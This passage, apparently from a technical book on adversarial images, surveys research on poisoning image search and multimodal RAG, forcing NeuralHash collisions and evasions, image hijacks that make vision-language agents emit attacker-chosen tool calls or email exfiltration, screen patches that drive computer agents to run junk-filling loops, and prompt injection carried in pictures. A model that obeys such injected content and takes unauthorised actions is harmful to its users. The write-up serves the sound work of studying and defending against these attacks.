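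To compute the hub, they averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They then used 1,000 steps of PGD, with a budget of 16/255, to move a picture's embedding towards that average. They added the picture to a collection of 5,000 and searched with 25,000 captions. The hub came first for about 21,000 of them. No unaltered picture came first for more than 102.

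The correct picture came first for 48.4 per cent of the captions before the attack and 10.9 per cent after it. It was among the first ten for 81.0 per cent before and 79.8 per cent after, because a single hub, even when it ranks first, pushes the correct picture down by only one place. Several hubs could push it down further, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one at a time.

A watch seller may prefer a picture that appears only in searches for watches. Such a picture also attracts less attention. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 groups with similar meanings and computed hubs that each targeted one group. These hubs ranked first for every caption in the chosen group and for 8.6 per cent of the original captions overall.

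The attack is much weaker when the query is also a picture. Pictures in ImageBind have an average cosine of 0.292 with one another but only 0.014 with texts, so a genuine match between two pictures is harder to outrank. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the hub came first for only 5.5 per cent of the queries. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image search application from the database company Pinecone, using a public model as a substitute for Pinecone's own. The hub came first for 7.5 per cent of the queries and was among the first five for 31.7 per cent, compared with 0.5 and 2.5 per cent by chance.

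As with classifiers, a substitute has to resemble the target model. The hub came first in about 76 per cent of text searches when the substitutes included a close relative of the target, and in at most 0.2 per cent otherwise. The need for a close relative gives only limited protection, because many companies build on the same few public models.

One defence compares each stored picture with a bank of typical queries. If a picture comes first for any of them, the program lowers its score in later searches according to how closely it matches queries in the bank. The defence reduced the general hub's share of first places from 85.1 per cent to zero and slightly improved ordinary searches. Hubs aimed at one group of captions still came first for 95.3 per cent of their targets, because few queries in the bank concern any one subject. The program also has to repeat the comparison whenever somebody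 uploads a picture, or a new hub will work until the next update.

### Poisoned collections for language models

A program can also pass the search results to a vision-language model, which uses them to answer the user's question. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A company might store each page of its manuals as a picture so the model can use the diagrams and tables too. Someone who plants a page in the collection can influence the answers other people receive.

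The planted page has to achieve two things. The search must find it, and the model must give the attacker's answer after seeing it. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, combined both goals in one loss,

L = 2 · L_R + L_G,

where L_R falls as the page's embedding gets closer to the targeted questions, and L_G falls as the model's answer gets closer to the attacker's text. They minimised it with 250 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. They tested collections of 1,000 and 1,538 pages and planted a single picture each time.

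The table shows how often the program found the planted page in the smaller collection when the attacker knew all the models. For the attack on one chosen question, Shereen and colleagues started from five pictures, so those figures are coarse. The attack on all questions was meant to make the model reply "I will not reply to you!" to everybody. Shereen and colleagues tested it on questions they hadn't used to compute the picture.

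| Embedding model | One chosen question: planted page first | Any question: planted page first | Any question: planted page in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 5 of 5 | 90 to 98% | 99 to 100% |
| ColPali | 2 or 3 of 5 | 0% | 5 to 6% |
| GME | 3 or 4 of 5 | 0% | 13 to 19% |

CLIP-L is a popular general model, but it isn't designed to search documents. Even without an attack, it ranked a correct page first for only 21 per cent of the questions, compared with 67 per cent for ColPali and 58 per cent for GME. As in ImageBind, its text embeddings lie far from its picture embeddings, which makes hubs easier to create. An operator who chooses a model made for documents therefore gets better answers and avoids the worst form of this attack, but is still exposed to the attack on a single question.

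Perturbations computed on entirely different models never got the planted page retrieved. Shereen and colleagues also asked two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, to draw a picture for a specific question. Gemini's pictures came first in three to five of five attempts, depending on the embedding model, but hardly changed the answers. GPT-5's came first in one or two of five, but brought the answers closer to the attacker's text when the model received them. They attribute the partial success to the words in the pictures. If so, the pictures are hostile content rather than adversarial images.

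Retrieving five pages instead of one defeated the original attack. When the attacker prepared for five pages, the attack worked again with CLIP-L, though less reliably. Another defence used a second model to judge whether the retrieved page and the answer were relevant. Shereen and colleagues tried three models as judges, and two of them rejected nearly all the attacks. An attacker could fool a judge by including it in the optimisation, but pictures that fooled one judge did not fool the others. The researchers conclude that judges do not make the system more robust, which seems too strong if the operator can keep the choice of judge secret.

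Some programs don't compare picture embeddings directly. *Vis-Poison* (2026), a study of poisoned picture collections, uses a model to write a short summary of each picture, then embeds the summary and uses that embedding to find the picture. In this setup, an attacker has to influence the wording of the summary instead of the direction of the picture's embedding.

### Perceptual hashes

Operators also compare uploads with lists of known illegal pictures. Perceptual hashes suit this task because they give pictures that look alike the same or nearly the same code. An ordinary cryptographic hash is unsuitable because changing a single pixel changes the code completely.

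In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use a perceptual hash called NeuralHash to look for known pictures of child sexual abuse before uploading photographs to its iCloud service. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the program from a Mac and described how it works:

1. The program shrinks the picture to 360 × 360 pixels.
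2. A network with 1.8 million weights turns it into an embedding z of 128 numbers.
3. The program multiplies z by a fixed table of weights B, which gives 96 numbers.
4. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0.

Each bit of the hash records which side of a boundary the embedding is on. Similar pictures usually have embeddings on the same side of most boundaries, so their hashes differ in few bits. But if a picture's embedding is close to a boundary, a tiny change to the picture is enough to flip that bit.

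An attacker can use this to evade detection. Struppek and colleagues used gradients to change the hash of every one of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, in about five steps on average. In another test, which limited them to changing a few pixels, altering about 22 of 129,600 was typically enough. Flipping one bit of the hash defeats a list that requires an exact match. A list that accepted near matches would not have helped much, since they could also flip more than half of the bits in every picture's hash with only moderate loss of image quality.

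Evading a hash list doesn't require gradients. In tests on almost 1.3 million pictures, rotating a picture by one degree changed more than 5 per cent of the bits in its hash, and mirroring it changed 29 per cent. Moderate JPEG compression changed only about 2 per cent. The recipient of a mirrored picture can mirror it back.

The opposite attack gives a harmless picture the hash of a banned one, which is called a collision. There are 2⁹⁶ possible hashes, or about 8 × 10²⁸, so unrelated pictures should rarely collide by accident. Struppek and colleagues forced collisions by minimising

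(1/96) Σ max(0, −tᵢ · yᵢ),

where yᵢ are the 96 numbers from the third step and tᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the target hash has a 1 or a 0 in that place. They added a second term to preserve the picture's appearance. As a stand-in for the secret list, they used the hashes of 20,580 photographs of dogs. The attack succeeded for 90.8 per cent of 10,000 pictures and took 1,190 steps on average. Many of the results had patches of colour, some of them conspicuous. For each picture they chose the closest hash on the list, so a collision with one particular hash may be harder.

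An attacker could send such pictures to innocent people to make them look like criminals, or send so many that human reviewers cannot keep up. The attacker first needs a hash from the list. Apple intended to store the list on its devices only in encrypted form, but anyone who has one of the banned pictures can compute its hash.

Programmers had published a few collisions before this study appeared. Apple replied that one match would not be enough to report an account, which would first need about 30. Apple's servers would then check the pictures with a second, secret hash, and a person would look at them before Apple reported anyone.

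The second hash protects well against forced collisions because the attacker cannot compute gradients for it. Struppek and colleagues also suggest a second hash, but point out that the company must then be able to decrypt the pictures, which weakens the promised privacy. None of these checks stops evasion, because a picture that doesn't match the list never reaches them. Apple postponed the scheme in September 2021 after widespread criticism, and announced in December 2022 that it had abandoned the scheme.

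## What changes when the model that sees the picture can call tools?

A false tag or hash does harm only when another program uses it. A vision-language model with tools can act on a picture at once, because the text it writes may be a command that the surrounding program executes. Suppose the car park uses such a model to handle complaints. A driver sends a photograph of a parking ticket with a short message, and the model can look up payments, write emails and call `refund(plate, amount)`. An agent is a program in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

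### From pixels to a tool call

A language model works on a sequence of vectors. The program splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a stored list of several thousand numbers. For a picture, a second network called the vision encoder supplies the vectors. In a common design, this works as follows:

1. The encoder, a vision transformer, computes a vector for each tile of the picture. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with tiles 14 pixels wide gives 256 vectors.
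2. A further layer converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for text.
3. The program places them in the same sequence as the operator's rules and the driver's message.

The same layers then process the whole sequence, and each position can use information from all earlier ones. Markers show where the user's message begins, but they are also vectors. Only training determines how strongly the model distinguishes a user's command from a sentence in a photograph.

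The model chooses each token of its reply from logits for its whole vocabulary. The probability of a whole reply t₁ … tₙ is

p(t | picture, text) = Πᵢ p(tᵢ | picture, text, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

The program around the model then checks what kind of reply it has received:

```
reply = model(rules, message, picture)
if is_tool_call(reply): run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
else: send(reply)
```

The picture affects every factor in the product, so it can affect which tool the program runs and which plate number and amount it passes on.

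An attacker could control slightly less than 10 bits of output from the classifier at the gate. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries up to 17 bits, so a 33-token reply carries up to about 560 bits. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) points out that attackers can pursue a wider range of goals because language models are versatile.

The attacker is still limited to the tools the operator has connected. An assistant whose only tool is `refund` can't delete files. But some agents have a tool that runs code or command-line commands. With such a tool available, a picture can make the model write a new program, which the agent then runs, whereas the perturbation at the gate could only select among paths the programmer had already written.

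### Readable instructions and perturbations

The driver could write on the ticket, in plain letters, that the assistant should refund £500. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in data that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Instructions written in a picture are hostile content, like the text that appeared when Gemini CLI shrank a file. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights and can try the same picture on any model that can read text in images.

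Similar attacks work without a picture. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes a calendar invitation whose title contained an instruction to delete an event. When the user asked Google's Gemini to read out the week's events, Gemini's calendar agent read the title and deleted an event.

A perturbation contains nothing to read. The attacker chooses the exact reply and searches for small pixel changes that make the model produce it, whatever the user asks:

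minimise Σ_c −log p(t(c) | x + δ, c), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where c runs over many possible messages from users and t(c) is the reply that the attacker wants for each. This resembles the attack on the text reader Tesseract, but the target can be a tool call. It requires the weights of the model or of a good substitute.

In *When Images Fool AI Models* (Communications of the ACM), the researcher Ashwinee Panda explains that finding the right words for such an attack is harder than changing a few pixels. One reason is that an attacker can change a colour value by a small step in the direction of the gradient, but can only replace a token with a different token.

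### Image hijacks

In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues attacked LLaVA, an open model that combines a vision encoder with the language model Llama 2. They assumed full access to its weights, used PGD with 52,000 ordinary instructions to craft the pictures, and tested the pictures with 1,000 other instructions. Each search took up to 12 hours on one graphics processor.

One attack made LLaVA recommend a download from the attacker's website, always in the same words. Another made it write a call to an email function that would send the user's message to the attacker. The second attack is harder because the model must format the call exactly right and copy in a message that is different each time.

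| What the attacker may change | Fixed sentence | Email call |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value by 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Every colour value by 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| Every colour value by 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Every colour value by 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| A fixed patch, 60 pixels wide | 95% | 4% |
| A fixed patch, 100 pixels wide | 100% | 92% |
| A patch in random positions, 160 pixels wide | 98% | 0% |
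| A patch in random positions, 200 pixels wide | 99% | 36% |

The success rate of the email attack drops when the perturbation budget rises from 4/255 to 8/255, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The search therefore missed better solutions, and these figures understate what is possible. A patch that works in any position is much harder to make. At 160 pixels, such a patch already covers half the picture, a serious obstacle for an attacker who controls one advertisement on a web page.

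For comparison, Bailey and colleagues tested an existing text attack that added 32 optimised tokens to each message. It made the model output the fixed sentence in 13.5 per cent of cases and never produced a working email call.

The abstract reports success rates above 80 per cent for all four types of attack and states that small perturbations are enough. This overstates the results for one type, which was meant to make LLaVA answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. That attack reached 85 per cent only when there was no limit on how much the image could change, and 5 per cent when the limit was 8/255. The email attack tested only what the model wrote, as the assistant that would have sent the message was hypothetical.

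A month later, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) focused on tool use in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*. They showed that adversarial images can make a model use tools as the attacker wishes. A 2024 survey, *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts*, lists their target as LLaMA-Adapter V2, another open model, and the attacker as a third party rather than the user.

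### Patches on the screen of a computer agent

Some agents operate a whole computer. They take a screenshot, decide what to do, and then move the mouse, type or run code. Anyone who can get a picture onto the screen can therefore send input to the model. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MIP against Agent*, using "malicious image patches" placed in either the desktop background or a social media post. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen.

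The agent came from Windows Agent Arena, a test environment from Microsoft, and used the open model Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion weights. Before the model sees a screenshot, a screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and icons and lists them as text. The patch must not change these boxes and must still work after the screenshot is resized. The researchers assumed full access to the model and set ε to 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255. In the desktop background, they faded the perturbation towards the edges of the patch, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255.

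The researchers chose two target replies. The first, 33 tokens long, made the agent open a command line and start an endless loop that fills the computer with junk data. The second, 52 tokens long, made it open a pornographic website. They call the first a memory overflow, but it isn't memory corruption, since the agent would type an ordinary command.

A patch computed for a single task and screenshot always worked for that pair and often for other tasks, but never on a different screenshot. The group then computed patches for 12 tasks and 12 screenshots together, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps. The table shows how these patches did under new conditions. The first column of results is for when the model always picks its most probable token, and the second is for when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

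| What was new | Most probable token | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| Tasks, screenshots and screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Screenshots, after the agent had found the page itself | 42–67% | 38–45% |

Some conditions favoured the attack, since the altered post was always first in the feed and no icon covered the patch on the desktop. A trial counted as a success when the model wrote exactly the chosen reply.

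Aichberger and colleagues also describe a computer worm, in which a hijacked agent shares the picture and other agents come across it. They call this a first demonstration, but neither of the two target replies makes an agent share anything, so they did not test the worm, although it is plausible.

These patches make the model write a long, exact reply, but a perturbation can also just change how the model describes a picture. In an example from *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), LLaVA describes a picture of pasta as friends gathered around a pizza.

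### Why the pictures rarely work on another model

An attacker who lacks the model's weights again has to compute the picture on a substitute model. Bailey and colleagues tested pictures computed on LLaVA against BLIP-2, another open model, and pictures computed on BLIP-2 against LLaVA, and none worked. A picture computed jointly on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, succeeded in 99.8 per cent of trials on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell somewhat during the search, so the group thought that using a larger set of models might help.

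Aichberger and colleagues computed one patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision. It succeeded in at least 92 per cent of trials on each of them but never on a fourth version, the largest model before it was trained to follow instructions. The patch failed there even though the trained version of the same model was among the three. With classifiers, by contrast, an attack computed on a published model often works on a slightly adapted one.

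The length of the reply probably explains part of this, because the model has to produce every token correctly, whereas a classifier has to make only one mistake. If a model gives each of 33 tokens a probability of 99 per cent, it writes the whole reply in about 72 per cent of random draws. If the attack transfers so well that another model gives each token 50 per cent, which would be remarkable, that model still writes the whole reply only about once in 8.6 billion draws.

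In *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues reached a similar result for images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. According to Aichberger and colleagues, images computed on models that attach a ready-made vision encoder to a language model worked only on the models used to compute them. Rando and colleagues found the same limit in models that process pictures and text together from the start. Aichberger and colleagues still regard transfer as an open problem and cite newer methods that may improve it.

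The limit applies to forcing a particular reply. Bailey and colleagues mention two studies from 2023, one of them on Google's Bard, in which perturbations carried over to models that the attacker couldn't inspect and changed what those models took the picture to show. This weaker effect may be enough for the driver. If the assistant reads £90 on the ticket instead of £9, it may call `refund` with the wrong amount without anyone forcing the exact words of the call.

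### Readable instructions and the models of 2026

Readable instructions don't have this transfer problem, so the attack's success depends mainly on whether the model follows them. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same injected instructions, once as text and once as a picture of that text. They propose turning untrusted text into pictures as a defence, but their results also show how often the attack works when the attacker sends a picture.

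In the first test, a model had to answer questions about a document that also contained an instruction to call a tool. An attack succeeded if the model called that tool, with any arguments. The second test used banking tasks and a pool of stronger attacks from two automated searches and seven experts who spent 144 hours writing them. This test counted a success if any attack in the pool worked. The table shows the success rates for eight of the models.

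| Model | Document, text | Document, picture | Banking, text | Banking, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 46.4% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | not tested | not tested |
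| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 64.3% | not tested | not tested |

The choice of model matters at least as much as the form of the instruction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all the fixed attacks in a picture, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a large commercial model, called the attacker's tool in more than half of the cases. The zeros in the third column don't show that a model is safe, because the last column shows that a determined attacker succeeded against every model. These tests used only readable text, so they don't show how the models respond to perturbations.

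Zhang and colleagues think models are less likely to obey instructions in pictures because companies train them to follow instructions mainly with text. Their evidence is fairly good. For the open model Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised the success rate of injected text from 2.4 to 69.0 per cent, but raised the rate for injected pictures only from 0 to 4.8 per cent. When the group trained three open models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, the success rate of picture attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Training an agent to work from screenshots may therefore remove some of this accidental protection.

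This seems to contradict earlier findings that models often refuse a harmful request less reliably when it is presented as a picture. Zhang and colleagues answer that refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviours, and that both are weaker when the text is in a picture.

### The same command as text, transcript and picture

A model may ignore an instruction in a picture because it can't read it. If so, the attack would work better on models that read images more accurately. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They planted commands in 191 documents and asked six models ordinary questions about them, warning the models that the documents were untrusted. The commands told the model to append a code to its answer, put the answer in a certain format, or replace it with a fixed phrase.

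For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they compared three versions of 89 documents, using only the append and format commands:

| Version of the document | Commands executed |
|---|---|
| Original text | 70.96% |
| Text that OCR had read from the page image | 41.80% |
| Page image | 1.11% |

OCR errors may explain some of the difference between the first two rows, but they can't explain the last row, because the model followed the faulty transcript far more often than the page it came from. Correcting the OCR errors in the command itself raised the rate by only about three points, too little to be sure the correction had any effect.

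Other tests support this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed more than 90 per cent of the append and format commands on page images but executed only 38 per cent of the append commands and 58 per cent of the format commands. GPT-5-nano transcribed about half and executed none. The web-browsing program based on Gemini 3 Flash, described earlier, also detected hidden instructions much more often than it acted on them.

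The middle row matters because many such programs run OCR first and pass the transcript to the model as text. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, warns that this text can reach the model without any record of where it came from, and that later steps may then treat it as an instruction. His experiments used only text, but the figures for Qwen fit his argument. At the car park, an OCR step intended to help the assistant read tickets could also make it more likely to follow instructions a driver has written on one.

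The 1.11 per cent figure does not apply to picture attacks in general. In the full set of documents, Qwen still executed 77.96 per cent of the commands to replace the answer when they were on a page image. Enlarging the type from size 20 to 32 raised that attack's success rate by more than 25 percentage points. When the attacker could put the command on a separate page and try up to eight wordings, the format command eventually worked on every document, both as text and as an image. With GPT-5-nano, by contrast, a clear gap between text and images remained at every number of attempts tested.

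### The effect of the user's permission

Liu and colleagues then kept the pages the same and changed only the user's message. In one version, the user prohibited the kind of operation commanded in the document, and in the other, the user permitted it without repeating the command.

With permission, Qwen followed many more of the append and format commands in page images, and Gemini followed all of them. The images were identical with and without permission, so both models must have been able to read the command in many of the cases where they had not followed it. With permission, GPT-5-nano followed nearly all the commands in text but far fewer in images, so poor reading may still be part of the explanation for that model.

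The experiment supports the claim that a picture's effect depends on what the user has authorised, but it doesn't show that withholding permission is a reliable protection. Qwen executed nearly all the append and format commands in text even when the user had prohibited them. None of the commands called a tool, and a model might treat a bank transfer differently from an extra line in an answer. The result does suggest that ordinary requests carry a risk, because a user who tells an agent to follow the steps in an attached screenshot has given permission for whatever steps the picture contains.

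### A command that spreads across the page

Qwen's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could also look for the command inside the model. They blocked all other positions in the sequence from using the positions that held the command. This cut the append command's success rate from 90.6 per cent to zero for text, but only from 53.1 to 46.9 per cent for page images. The attack on images stopped only when they blocked the whole page.

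This happens because the vision encoder makes each tile's vector depend on the other tiles too, so the vectors for the rest of the page contain traces of the command when they reach the language model. When the researchers kept the block and replaced the vectors for the rest of the page with those of a clean page, the model no longer executed the command. Deleting only the vectors for the suspicious words would leave these traces in place, so a filter would have to paint over the words in the picture before the encoder runs.

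## Have such attacks worked outside the laboratory?

Evidence that a picture attack works comes in four grades. In a digital test, researchers feed altered pixels straight to a model. In a printed-object test, they put a print or physical object in front of a camera. In a product test, they attack something people already buy or use. In a real attack, somebody uses the method on a victim for their own ends.

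Most of the experiments described so far are digital tests, while those on cloud tagging services, Gemini CLI and the ZKTeco terminal are product tests. Computed perturbations have had mixed results in product tests, and no real attack using one is well documented. But malformed images have helped attackers install spyware on people's phones.

### Photographs of printed pictures

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio computed adversarial images with full knowledge of the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They printed the images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, held roughly straight in front of the page in normal indoor light. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each setting.

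The classifier correctly labelled 79.8 per cent of the photographed originals, but only 36.4 per cent of the photographed adversarial images made by FGSM with a budget of 16 steps out of 255. The attack still worked after printing, but other attacks were less robust. Kurakin and colleagues measured a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. It was 12.5 per cent for FGSM, 40.4 per cent for an iterative version of FGSM, and 72.2 per cent for an iterative attack that aimed for the least likely class.

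The more refined attacks probably did worse because their many small steps fit the perturbation to exact pixel values, which a photograph doesn't reproduce. Selecting only pictures that the network had confidently misclassified before printing didn't help either, as the iterative method's destruction rate rose to 60 per cent.

The group also fooled a demonstration phone app that ran a different model from the one they had used to compute the pictures. This was still a printed-object test, since the app was a programmer's sample rather than a product.

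### What distance, angle, light and compression do

As a camera moves away from a printed picture, each pixel covers more of the print and averages out more of the perturbation. Suppose the picture fills 200 × 200 camera pixels close up and 20 × 20 from further away. Each distant pixel then averages 100 of the near ones. If the perturbation changes each near pixel by +8 or −8 at random, the changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 8/√100 = 0.8, less than one step of a colour value.

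A change of angle shifts and stretches the pattern. In the linear example, the perturbation works because each change has the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by. If the pattern moves by even one pixel, many changes are multiplied by a different weight, and the perturbation loses part of its effect.

Changes in lighting weaken an attack less, because they brighten or darken neighbouring pixels together and leave most of the pattern intact. JPEG compression does more damage because it saves space by storing fine detail less precisely. Kurakin and colleagues tested these effects separately on 1,000 pictures. Changes in brightness and contrast stopped fewer than 5 per cent of the FGSM images from fooling the classifier, and fewer than 20 per cent of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80 or 90 per cent of the images from iterative attacks.

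An attacker can prepare for all this by averaging over simulated views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call the method Expectation Over Transformation. With t for a random combination of angle, distance, lighting and noise, and d for the visible difference between two pictures, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

E over t of [ log p(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

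As in the search for a patch, the program follows the average gradient over many random variations. A pattern that works from only one angle does little to improve the average result, so the search favours patterns that work from most angles. The method extends to solid objects because, for a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered view is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, plus a constant. This lets the program pass the gradient back from the view to the surface.

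Athalye and colleagues had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour, then took 100 photographs of each from many sides. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly in 10. A perturbation has to be larger to work across a wider range of views, so these objects carry visible patterns. They conclude that adversarial examples are a practical concern for real-world systems, but their test used a public research classifier whose weights they knew.

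### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, arranged black and white stickers on a real stop sign to look like graffiti. Their search for a perturbation averaged over real photographs of signs and simulated changes, kept the perturbation inside a mask on the sign, and penalised colours a printer can't reproduce.

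The group attacked a classifier they had trained on 17 types of American road sign. It labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. The scores were sometimes close, such as 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". The group then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour while recording video on a phone, and the attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled.

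This test also used a printed object. The group knew the model's weights and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, which a car's software has to do itself. With partly random crops, the share of pictures labelled "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70 per cent on average. Another group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, often at several sizes, before it can name it. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool the YOLO detector, so the dispute soon turned to actual cars.

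### Small squares on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S. The researchers had already broken into the car's computer, so they could feed it pictures and read the scores its neural network gave them.

Researchers first targeted a car's automatic wipers, which start when a neural network detects rain in a camera image. In a digital test, a gradient-free search raised the rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 through barely visible changes to the image. The researchers could not reproduce these changes in front of the car, so they placed a television in view of the camera, displayed computer-generated textures, and used the car's rain score to choose better ones. The wipers eventually started on a dry windscreen.

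Tencent Keen Security Lab could hide a lane marking from the Tesla only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would notice them, and concluded that the car's lane recognition was robust. Creating a false lane was easier. The researchers stuck a few small squares on the ground at an intersection, and the car, steering itself, treated them as the continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lane markings. That would explain both results, because a network that accepts fragments of a line as a lane can still recognize a partly covered marking but can also mistake a few squares for one.

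Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override the system with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. It dismissed the wiper test because nobody drives with a television in front of the windscreen. The first reply depends on the driver being attentive, but CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* reported that Californian police had arrested a Tesla driver the year before for allegedly falling asleep at the wheel while drunk. Tesla also said it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the research. This is some evidence about real attacks, though Tesla has an interest in the answer.

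### Four commercial cars

Keen's researchers had access to the inside of the car. An ordinary attacker would have to compute a sticker on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including Eykholt's, and computed each on two substitute models. They drove past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

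Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gives five functions to attack and 30 combinations. The team tried each combination three times.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car, and they worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The attack with the best published record, which had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed completely.

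Part of the explanation may be that cars store detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed the place where it had stood.

To hide a sign from a car that remembers the signs it has detected, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack works at each with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, it hides the sign throughout in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of drives. Making a false sign appear takes just one success, so an attack with only a 10 per cent chance at each moment works in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of drives. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks dropped from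 a published range of about 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car the stickers fooled did remember signs, and no attack worked on the car without this memory. Differences between the substitute models and the cars' own probably matter too. Wang and colleagues tested only in bright sunshine and at walking pace. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one car model from each of four.

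### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, for real attacks and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for fake login pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check.

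Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found easy tricks that attackers have used for decades. For example, a fake page can load a bank's logo after the detector has taken its snapshot.

The result of a 2021 competition is consistent with this. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, an afternoon of work may be more expensive than 300 extra queries. The group reviewed 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences, and only three gave any cost in money.

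Spam filters also make it hard to run the searches that work in digital tests. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's filter as a series of layers, the first of them meant to stop attacks that send many queries. Few messages reach the deep-learning models at the end. The filter also doesn't act immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message made the difference.

Some real attacks on recognition models are simple edits that don't require gradients. To get banned pictures past moderation, advertisers of pornography on Chinese social networks have added noise to their pictures, rotated them or covered parts of them.

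Better-funded attackers might behave differently, and the phishing study could have missed them because it sampled only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who computes a perturbation can keep adjusting it until the detector classifies the page as harmless with high confidence, and the experts would never see that page. In their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious than in their paper's title, saying "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

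Later work has not settled the question. Miao (2023) tested Google's phishing-page detector, which issued more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022, and found that a known evasion technique still worked against one of its two classifiers. The test does not show that attackers have used the technique. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and did not search for new evidence.

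### A WebP picture that installed spyware

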